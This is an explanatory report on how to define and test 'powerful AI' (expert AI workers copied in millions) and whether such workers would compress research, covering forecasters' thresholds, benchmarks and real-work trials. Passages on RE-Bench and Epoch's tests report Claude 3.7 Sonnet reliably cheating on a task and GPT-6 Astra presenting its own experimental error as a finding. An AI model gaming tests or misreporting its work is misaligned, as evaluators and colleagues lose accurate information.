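# Expert-level AI workers that can be copied cheaply: how to tell when they exist and how much they would speed up research

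## What the claim says and where it came from

Several AI developers and forecasters expect AI systems that can do a top expert's computer work in most fields, work unsupervised for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies at once. They also expect such a workforce to compress years of research into months. The best-known version of this claim is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. He calls such a system "powerful AI" because he finds the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) imprecise and loaded with hype, and he sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the risks of the same systems.

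In plain words, his conditions are these:

- The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet. Through these it can order materials, give people instructions or direct an experiment, and it does all of it better than the most capable humans.
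- Someone can hand it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it goes away and does the task, asking for clarification where a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where a copy has to wait for the physical world or for slow software.
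- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or team up on one, perhaps with some groups of copies tuned for particular jobs.

This is a high bar. A system only as good as a solid professional would not meet it, and neither would a brilliant one that needed someone to check on it every hour. Other definitions set different bars, some much lower. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and he concedes in the 2024 essay that AI companies can seem like propagandists when they praise AI. His forecasts therefore need checking against evidence from people with less at stake.

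### Two separate claims

Amodei makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The existence claim is that workers like these will exist. The compression claim is that, once they do, research will go many times faster. For biology, he guesses that 50 to 100 years of progress would happen in 5 to 10.

Even if every condition on the list held tomorrow, cells in a dish would still take days to grow, and a million software biologists would have to wait for them. Amodei makes this point himself, with particle physics as one of his examples. Physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that even a superintelligence would do drastically better with the same data, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He borrows a question from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains very little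 from another pilot, and one can similarly ask how much another unit of intelligence adds to a given problem when data, laboratory time or legal permission is scarce. Amodei thinks the answer differs from field to field. He finds it equally implausible that a country of geniuses would transform the world in days and that it would hardly matter.

Some of the compression could also happen without the geniuses. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay that AI was already writing much of the code at Anthropic and substantially speeding up work on the next generation of models. Nobody at the time was claiming that those models met the six conditions. If this company's account of itself is even roughly right, some speed-up comes well before powerful AI.

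The two claims also need different evidence. Test scores and records of long unsupervised tasks help show whether the workers exist. Testing whether they speed up research requires comparing how much research gets done with how much would have been done without them. This report covers existence first, because any estimate of the speed-up depends on how many workers there are and what they can do.

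### Where the idea came from

Amodei's version has at least three ancestors, and each contributed a different piece.

The oldest source is a 1966 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Many later retellings drop that proviso. His argument depends on the machine's ability rather than the number of copies, since one sufficiently clever machine would be enough to start the process.

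Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, brought the number of AI workers into the argument. His *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (August 2021) described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA would not have to be smarter than people. Karnofsky argued that the supply of human minds, which grows slowly, limits innovation today. If AI systems were as good as people at finding better and cheaper ways to make more AI systems, more ideas would lead to more AI researchers, who would have more ideas, and so on.

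Karnofsky soon raised a doubt about his own argument in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He stood by what he had said would follow from automating everything in research, but asked what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of it. He thought this was the weakest part of his argument. The last 1% might hold up the rest, in which case a workforce that looked nearly complete would deliver a small fraction of the promised speed-up.

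The picture of AI as an employee dates from June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like any new hire, messages its colleagues, uses their software, and works on its own for the equivalent of weeks to finish a project. He argued that AI does not have to automate every science at first, because automating AI research would be enough to lead to the rest, and AI researchers work on computers (they read papers, think of an idea, code up an experiment, interpret the result and start again). Millions of automated researchers, he argued, could then plausibly compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

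Four months later Amodei's list included ability beyond the best humans, vast numbers, and the habits of a good employee. He expected less than Aschenbrenner did from the loop in which AI builds better AI. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that the loop would probably happen but would matter less than readers might imagine, because things other than intelligence would come to limit the pace. By January 2026 he was discussing the loop in the main text, and he thought AI might be only one to two years from the point where one generation builds the next on its own. Anyone who quotes "years of research in months" should say which research they mean, because progress in AI algorithms happens inside computers and progress in medicine mostly does not. AI research could therefore speed up a lot while medical research barely sped up at all.

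### Training, inference, tokens and agents

An AI model of the current kind is a very large collection of numbers, together with a program that does arithmetic on them. The numbers are the strengths of the connections between units in an artificial neural network, and training sets them. Karnofsky explains training with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It began by making random moves. After each game, the training procedure strengthened some connections and weakened others, so that positions that had led to a win for White became slightly more associated with White winning. After an enormous number of games, the network could tell good positions from bad ones, and it kept that ability.

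Language models start with a different exercise, predicting the next piece of a text over and over across a large part of what people have written. Developers then train them further on conversations and on tasks with checkable answers. Training adjusts the numbers on the same principle. It is slow and expensive, and when it stops, whatever the model has learned is stored in the numbers.

Inference is running the finished model, which ordinarily doesn't change its numbers. The model takes in text as tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than a word, and produces its output one token at a time, each depending on all those before it. For a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, tokens are also a rough measure of how much thinking it has done. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. A few hundred tokens then correspond to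 a few minutes of human thought, some hundreds of thousands to a working week, and millions to several months. He offers this as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it should be treated only as that, because the count includes tokens spent on unproductive reasoning.

An AI agent is a model running in a loop. It acts, observes the result, and acts again, whereas a chatbot stops after each reply. For example, an agent asked to fix a program that crashes starts by writing a command to run the program. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the error message to the model's input. The model then writes further commands, perhaps to open the file where the error arose, change a line, and run the program again. This continues until the crash is gone or the agent gives up. An AI worker is one running copy of a model that works like this without a person directing each step. An organisation's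 AI workforce is all the AI workers it can run at once on its hardware.

The loop makes a large difference even when the model inside it stays the same. Aschenbrenner reported that GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software-engineering tasks, by itself, and between 14% and 23% inside the early coding agent Devin. Those scores are from 2024 and very old by the standards of the field, but they still show that testing a model alone can underestimate the worker built from it.

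### The argument from copying

Most of the conditions on Amodei's list describe an impossibly good human worker, but the list also requires that the worker can be copied, which no human can be. A leading scientist takes decades to train, works on a few problems at a time, and eventually retires. A rival who wants one just as good has to find another person and wait for them to be trained. For a model, the training run takes the place of those decades and produces a file. Adding a second worker means running another copy of the file, which takes more chips and electricity.

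If a single AI worker ever meets the threshold, the number of others depends on how much compute (computing hardware, and the operations it performs) its owner can spare. The owner will have a lot, because the hardware that trained the model becomes available to run it. Human experts can't be copied, so the existence of one genius doesn't help predict when there will be a million.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel applies this idea to a company. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and history, wrote the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Firms today struggle to hire and train talent. He asks what Google would be like with a million AI engineers, each as good as its most celebrated ones, with their judgement and unwritten know-how intact. Because the cost of training is spread over every copy, the firm could justify giving the original an education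 too expensive for any human, with doctorate-level knowledge of every relevant field and close familiarity with all of the company's code. The firm could also copy whole teams that had worked well together and put them on a thousand projects at once. Each copy could pass what it learned to the others, whereas people have to teach one another over years.

Dwarkesh Patel says that once a firm has one AI engineer of the highest class, another copy "costs pennies". That price covers only making the copy, which costs close to nothing for any file. Running the copy is a separate expense, and in the same essay Patel says that an AI worker's cost in any role will be the compute it consumes. He expects this cost to be enormous for some roles, and imagines Google sensibly spending $100 billion a year on compute for a single AI chief executive. So once talent can be copied, compute is still scarce,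 and we can calculate how many workers a given amount of hardware supports.

The essay also assumes the existence claim. It describes a world that already has AI able to do basically anything a human can do, so it offers no evidence that such a world is coming. Even if that AI exists, Patel gives his description only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

A more practical doubt is whether the copies would know enough about the particular workplace. Much of an employee's value lies in knowing why the code looks as it does, whom to ask, and what went wrong last time. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago, and he proposes teaching one AI worker the job and then copying it. This seems right to me for knowledge that somebody in the company already has, and it would be an advantage over training people one by one.

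Copying does less for knowledge that nobody has yet. The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2026) points out that even an AI worker able to learn on the job would often build up its background at the pace a human engineer does. It has to read the code, talk to people and see projects through, and it cannot learn from releasing a feature until the feature is out. Only after one copy has been through this can a million others benefit at once.

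---

The last sentence of the second-to-last paragraph has a garbled phrase that needs correcting before printing. The sentence should read: "For knowledge that somebody in the company already has, this would be a real advantage over training people one by one."

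## Writing the threshold so that a system can pass or fail it

Amodei's description of powerful AI is too vague to test. Two evaluators could get identical results from the same system on the same tasks and still disagree about whether it qualifies, if one reads "most relevant fields" as six in ten and the other as nine in ten.

The wording of a threshold can shift its forecast date by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of how AI could automate its own development, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable, even though the first would seem to imply the second.

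### What each condition leaves open

The claim combines five conditions: expert competence, breadth, speed, autonomy over many steps, and cheap copying. Each one needs some decisions before anyone can test it.

A test of expert competence has to specify how much time the experts get as well as who they are. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind the AI 2027 scenario, discusses RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people and AI systems earn a numerical score. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. An AI system that scored 0.4 would beat a typical expert who had two hours but lose to the same expert who had eight.

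Measuring breadth requires a list of tasks and a way to weight them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort their work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating. An AI worker could build all the code and datasets and run all the experiments while people still chose every project. The percentage of research it had automated would then depend on whether one counted tasks, hours or wages.

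The share of tasks AI can do also differs from the share of jobs it can do in full. Suppose AI can do 95% of all tasks, and the 5% it can't do are spread randomly across jobs. There is then only a 36% chance that AI can do every task in a job with 20 tasks (0.95 to the power of 20).

Lifland and Jurkovic measure speed by how long a worker takes to finish a task, explicitly not by how fast it writes or "thinks". If half the time a task takes is spent waiting for an experiment, a worker that does the other half 50 times faster still finishes the whole task less than twice as fast. Amodei is less precise about speed. His definition gives 10 to 100 times human speed, but later in his January 2026 essay he describes AI as running "hundreds of times faster" than people and, in the same sentence, describes his imagined country as taking ten cognitive actions for every human one.

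Autonomy has three parts: how long the task is, how often the worker succeeds, and how much help it gets. A worker that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time, and never catches its own mistakes, finishes only 11% of its projects without an error. Help is the easiest to leave out. OpenAI reports that over six months in 2026, more than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. A success rate that includes those tasks measures how well the AI worker does with human help.

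To define cheap copying, the threshold needs to specify a total cost per success, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking. If an attempt costs *c* to run and *h* to check, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, each success costs (*c* + *h*)/*p* on average. With $40 of compute, $100 of an expert's time and a 50% success rate, each success costs $280, seven times the compute bill for one attempt. The threshold also has to state what share of the hardware the copies can use, since chips that run AI workers can't run experiments at the same time.

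### The existing thresholds

Besides the forecasters' definitions, the table includes a working definition from *AGI*, a briefing by METR, which evaluates AI systems. It also has two levels from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. "Research taste" means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

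| Threshold | What a system must do | Type | Cost or hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields"; do tasks of "hours, days, or weeks"; run as "millions of instances" at "roughly 10–100x human speed" | Ability | The hardware that trained it |
| AGI (METR) | Automate "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", even complicated projects that take months | Ability | None |
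| Superhuman coder (Lifland and Jurkovic) | Run as 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers, each finishing AI-research coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer | Ability | 5% of the company's compute |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Be "as productive on their own as only human coders with no AIs" | Ability | 5% of the project's compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | Match the research taste of a staff made up entirely of top researchers, and qualify as an automated coder | Ability | 1% of compute, and 5% for the coding |
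| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | "Fully automate 95% of remote work jobs in the US" after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources | Ability | Any 10% of those jobs on half of US AI compute |
| Research intern (OpenAI) | "Carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Ability | None |
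| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | "Work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment" | Ability | None |
| High self-improvement (OpenAI) | Have the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", against a 2024 baseline | Outcome | None |
| Critical self-improvement (OpenAI) | Be "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | Ability or outcome | None |

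The last two rows commit OpenAI to specific actions. At High, it requires stronger security, and at Critical, it undertakes to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The wording comes from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but the company was rewriting it by August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anyone who wants to apply these levels should therefore check for a newer version first.

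Anthropic has also used an outcome threshold for AI research. According to the critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, Anthropic's threshold was twice the pace of research, while OpenAI's was five times the pace.

The superhuman coder is a much higher bar than the automated coder. An automated coder has to replace the coding staff, while a superhuman coder has to supply 30 times as many workers, each working at 30 times the best engineer's speed. That is at least 900 times the staff's throughput from the same 5% of compute. The AI Futures Project made the automated coder its headline milestone in December 2025, so comparisons with the April 2025 forecasts have to allow for the lower bar.

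Leaving out the cost makes a threshold too easy to meet. A system that needed $10 million of compute to do one month of expert work could meet METR's definition, but nobody would use it to replace a workforce.

### Choices in drafting

The threshold can require a system to meet every condition at once, or it can use a weighted score. The compression claim is a reason to require every condition, because strength in one often can't make up for weakness in another. For example, if a worker never finishes a project, a million copies of it won't finish any either. A weighted score, however, would show progress before any system passes.

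Lifland and Jurkovic show progress better by arranging their conditions as a ladder, in which each rung keeps the earlier requirements and adds one more. On the first rung, a system completes software projects that take people about a month, with 80% reliability and at human cost and speed. It gets clear instructions and automatic tests, and changes at most 10,000 lines of code. The next rung requires changing more than 20,000 lines in a codebase of over 500,000. After that, the system gets no tests and only a vague description of the task. Later rungs add several interacting projects, then the exact work of a leading AI company, then the 30-fold numbers and speed, and finally an allowance for anything the forecasters missed. An evaluator can report the highest rung a system has reached, which is more informative than an average.

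The comparison group might be the best experts or typical professionals. Typical professionals are more numerous and easier to recruit, which makes the measurement more consistent. They are also the right group for predicting how AI will affect ordinary office work. But if a field advances mainly through its few best people, a million average researchers might add little. Amodei's claim is also about workers better than the best experts. A 2023 Google DeepMind paper, which METR summarises, avoids a single threshold by defining five levels, from matching unskilled people to outperforming all skilled people. Reporting the percentage of experts that a system beats also avoids a single threshold and lets readers apply their own.

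AI research is a narrower target than all remote work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that AI companies may well automate it before most other work. It happens mostly on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. A threshold for AI research would therefore give earlier warning of the loop in which AI improves AI, but passing it wouldn't show that the same system can do a lawyer's or a biologist's job. It is also unclear exactly what counts as AI research. For example, improving how a model writes fiction requires the ability to judge fiction, and a definition should state whether that skill counts.

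The hardest choice is between testing an ability and observing an effect. Ability tests can give a result before a company puts a system to work, but someone then has to infer what we care about from the score. One such score is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Lifland's median estimate of the time horizon needed for a superhuman coder was ten years on an extrapolation of METR's test suite, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. The forecast's figure for real work, timed by the best people with strong incentives, was six months. The uncertainty came from deciding which test result would show that a system met the definition of the coder, which was itself precise.

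METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one assumption about how time horizons grow could move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Its author suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the matter, and prefers more direct measures such as uplift, meaning how much more people get done with AI than without it.

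Effects are also hard to define, because "the pace of AI progress" has no agreed unit. Chan and colleagues distinguish efficiency gains, where new systems do old tasks with less compute, from capability gains, where they do tasks that were previously impossible, but say it is unclear how to trade one off against the other. They define an intelligence explosion by its outcome, years of AI progress compressed into months or less, and say in a note that making this precise is "tricky". It can also be hard to tell what caused a speedup. If a company doubles its pace after buying twice as many chips, AI workers may account for little of the gain.

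Chan and colleagues use an outcome condition from Cunningham and colleagues, called self-sustaining acceleration, that in principle deals with this problem. AI systems meet it when they can accelerate AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. However, leading companies keep adding chips and staff, so an observer would have to estimate how AI progress would have gone without those additions.

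### A hypothetical system

The following system and company are invented, and so are all the figures. The company has 500 research engineers, and its system has these results:

- It finishes 90% of one-month coding projects from the company's own AI research without help, on average 12 times as fast as the best engineer.
- The company can run 20,000 copies on 5% of its compute.
- When all the human coders took three months off, those copies kept the coding going as fast as the coders had managed before they had AI.
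- It chooses experiments about as well as the company's median researcher.
- Outside AI research, it does expert-level work in 60% of US remote jobs.
- The company's AI progress runs at 1.8 times its 2024 pace.

This system is an automated coder, because the three-month trial is close to a direct test of that definition. It is not a superhuman coder. It has more than enough copies, at 40 per engineer, but each works at 12 times the best engineer's speed, and the definition requires 30. It is not a superhuman AI researcher either, because its research taste is ordinary. It easily qualifies as a research intern, and it very probably reaches the High level, since it gives each researcher far more help than one mid-career engineer could.

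The system misses Critical on both counts, and would narrowly miss a threshold that required doubling the pace. It also fails METR's definition and the 95% test, because 60% of remote jobs is well short of a vast majority. It isn't powerful AI by Amodei's definition either, because he requires millions of copies and the company could run only 400,000 even if it gave the system all its compute.

It is unclear whether the system counts as an automated AI researcher in OpenAI's sense. It seems to, because it furthers progress in deep learning under human supervision, but people still have to supply all the exceptional judgement.

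A weighted score would hide most of this. Suppose an evaluator gives a system 90 points out of 100 for competence, 60 for breadth, 100 for speed, 90 for autonomy and 40 for copying, an average of 76. A pure coding system with scores of 100, 5, 100, 95 and 80 would have the same average, even though it would be useless for almost everything except coding.

### How thresholds go wrong

Some thresholds are too vague for any system to fail. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* recounts that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped for "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. No test result could show that a system was not "legitimate". The company's September 2026 wording for the research intern is better because it specifies a length of task, but it gives no success rate and no limit on human direction. A simple way to check any definition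 is to have two people each describe a system that only just fails it. If they describe very different systems, the definition needs more work.

A narrow system can pass other thresholds. Lifland and Jurkovic's definition of a superhuman coder leaves out coming up with ideas and setting priorities. They expected the first such system to have at least middling research taste but didn't require it, so meeting the definition doesn't make a system a superhuman researcher. Systems can also pass tests without having the ability being tested. The two forecasters used only five of RE-Bench's seven tasks. They dropped one because models could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it and METR hadn't managed to make it attempt the task honestly.

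A precise number can also measure the wrong thing. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared capability thresholds for the whole industry, based on perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Over *N* tokens, it equals exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a random choice among ten equally likely tokens.

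Anyone with the model and an agreed text can compute perplexity, but predicting text is very different from finishing a month of research. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A company might still use a perplexity limit to decide when to run better tests.

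Thresholds based on outcomes tend to give late warning. OpenAI's example for Critical is a generation of models arriving in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace must last several months before the outcome condition applies. If "several" means seven, the company will by then have made almost three years of progress at the 2024 rate. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this objection. It adds that nobody has precisely defined a generational improvement and that OpenAI itself judges whether the threshold has been met, since self-improvement was the only tracked category in the document accompanying GPT-5.5 that had no external evaluators. OpenAI also includes an ability condition that could apply earlier, a superhuman research-scientist agent, but the framework gives no score that would identify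 one.

The critique proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. This would give an earlier and more public signal, but somebody would first have to build tasks that take skilled people months and pay people to complete them. A 50% success rate is also low for a worker that nobody supervises.

An ability threshold for AI research that avoids most of these faults could read as follows. After the model's training has ended, an outside body draws one-month projects from all six phases of a company's research. AI workers complete at least 80% of the projects in each phase, with no help after the initial brief. Expert judges who don't know who did the work rate it at least as highly as work by the top tenth of the company's researchers. The total cost, including failures and checking, is no higher than the cost of using human researchers,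 and 5% of the company's compute can run enough copies to replace the research staff. These numbers are debatable, and a stricter reader might want three-month projects or 95% success. The company would publish its pace of progress and its growth in compute with the verdict, so that outsiders could see whether the ability was having the predicted effect.

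## Testing expert skill across many fields

An evaluator can test expert competence in three ways. The cheapest is an exam-style benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that a program can mark in minutes. A more expensive way is to have the system produce a sample of professional work, such as a legal memo or a spreadsheet, which people from that profession compare with a colleague's version. The slowest and most informative way is to give the system a real assignment and ask the people who needed the work whether they would use it.

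Exams have almost stopped separating the best systems from experts. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September 2026 model, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends heavily on the software around the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports 99.9% with context-management features that OpenAI designed, but 62.7% with the foundation's standard software.

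AI models can still improve their scores on some exams. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which announces a rival model, reports a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can answer hard questions.

### How a high score can hide unusable work

Benchmark designers need tasks they can grade quickly and repeatedly, so they favour tidy tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls this searching under the streetlight. Much office work is untidy, and a benchmark that leaves out such work can't show how a system handles it.

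Leaving tasks out after the test can also distort a comparison. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed that its new GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. If those nine were unusually hard or easy, the gap across all 122 tasks would be different.

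A third problem is contamination. A model that was trained on the test questions can score well by remembering the answers. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but a developer can still train a model heavily on the same kind of question, which raises its score faster than the skill the test is supposed to measure.

The most serious problem in judging a worker is a check that unusable work can pass. Whitfill and colleagues (March 2026) studied AI-written code that passed a benchmark's automatic tests, and found that the projects' maintainers would not have accepted much of it into their projects. Automatic tests check whether a program behaves correctly in the cases somebody thought to test, but maintainers also have to read the code, fit it in with the rest of the project and repair it years later.

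Partial credit has a similar effect. The testing firm Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase from simulated projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of chat messages, emails, transcripts and data files, and graded the results against a rubric, a list of criteria that good work should meet. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score of any model, but The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that it met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Some of the difference arises because success rates multiply, as they do in projects with many steps. A system that meets each of ten criteria 66% of the time, independently, will meet all ten on 1.6% of tasks.

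The kind of error changed as models improved. Weak models missed relevant files or produced clearly unusable output, while strong ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. Those errors take longer to spot, so a better model can need more careful checking per mistake.

Some benchmarks grade work more as an employer would. IBTimes UK reports that on the main measure of Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, any work that gets an important fact wrong or makes up a citation scores zero, however good the rest is.

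### Samples of professional work

The best-known broad sample is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Its tasks are based on actual work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and the best models tested were approaching those experts in the quality of their work. GPT-5.2 matched them soon afterwards, according to Epoch AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, but AI's economic effects were still muted in February 2026.

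*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole freelance projects instead. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's two developers, describes the design on its results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The developers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $632.60. Each project came with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Trained evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects for which they judge the AI's version acceptable.

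At the launch in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Of the failed projects, 45.6% were of amateurish quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. A project could have more than one of these faults.

The same model can therefore look like an expert on one benchmark and a beginner on the other. GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval but completed at most 2.5% of the freelance projects. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes this gap to the content and context of the tasks, which seems right. Many of the freelance projects require design, video or audio software, and a system can write an excellent memo without being able to operate such software.

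Neither benchmark covers a complete job. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, work that takes a long time to evaluate, and work that requires dealing with the client directly. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that the tasks in both benchmarks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not show that AI could do all the work of a profession. For each task, somebody has already worked out what the client wants and gathered the necessary files, which is often a large part of the job.

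Scores on the freelance projects have since risen quickly. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, with Claude Opus 4.8 second at 8.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports these results, also describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The developers tuned the judge until it matched human verdicts on older models, then tested it on two newer models it had not graded before. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

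One bathroom renovation shows how such a mistake can happen. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of the new room, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader had to open the 3D file in the right program to find this out. The AI judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for tracking which one is ahead.

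By November 2026 Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for Fable 5.2, against 17.9% to 21.3% for the other models with a score in its table. If human evaluators graded the projects by the same standard as before, the best rate had more than doubled in about four months. If an AI judge with the old bias graded them, human evaluators would have given a rate between 14% and 18%, which would mean almost no progress since Fable 5. The 41.3% is therefore not reliable evidence of progress without knowing who graded the projects.

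### Real assignments

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work three times. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to automate three of his tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed widely from the original's. After two rounds of feedback totaling about 40 comments, a newsletter article still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

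Ho's remaining task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes him about two tedious hours. An agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of doing this task by the end of 2026. He also expected the article to take AI longer than the website, although he finds writing the article easier. How hard a task is for a person was a poor guide to how hard it would be for AI.

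Epoch AI ran a second, larger test in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had roughly the context a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

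The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met mainly the easier criteria. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who made this mistake without noticing would have wasted the experiment and misled colleagues.

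In November 2026 Epoch AI tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the test, including these two, met the standard for employees.

These tests come closest to measuring what an employer would want to know, but they cover one small organisation with its own house style. They are also harsher in one respect than Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which lets the worker ask for clarification when a smart employee would, and harsher than a real job, where a new hire gets corrections. The test also loses tasks as models master them. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If a test keeps dropping the tasks AI can do, models will keep failing it until almost no tasks are left,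 so evaluators should publish the retired tasks along with the scores.

### Research skill

The compression claim depends specifically on research ability. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested this ability with a method they call shadow evaluation, in which AI agents try to answer the question of a study that human researchers have not yet published. The agents cannot have seen the answer in training or find it online, and people who have spent months on the same question judge their work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, describes the results.

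Researchers wrote out the main research questions from two of their unpublished AI papers for AI agents to work on. The agents got six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing, and each run ended in a paper. The researchers unambiguously rejected both of the agents' papers.

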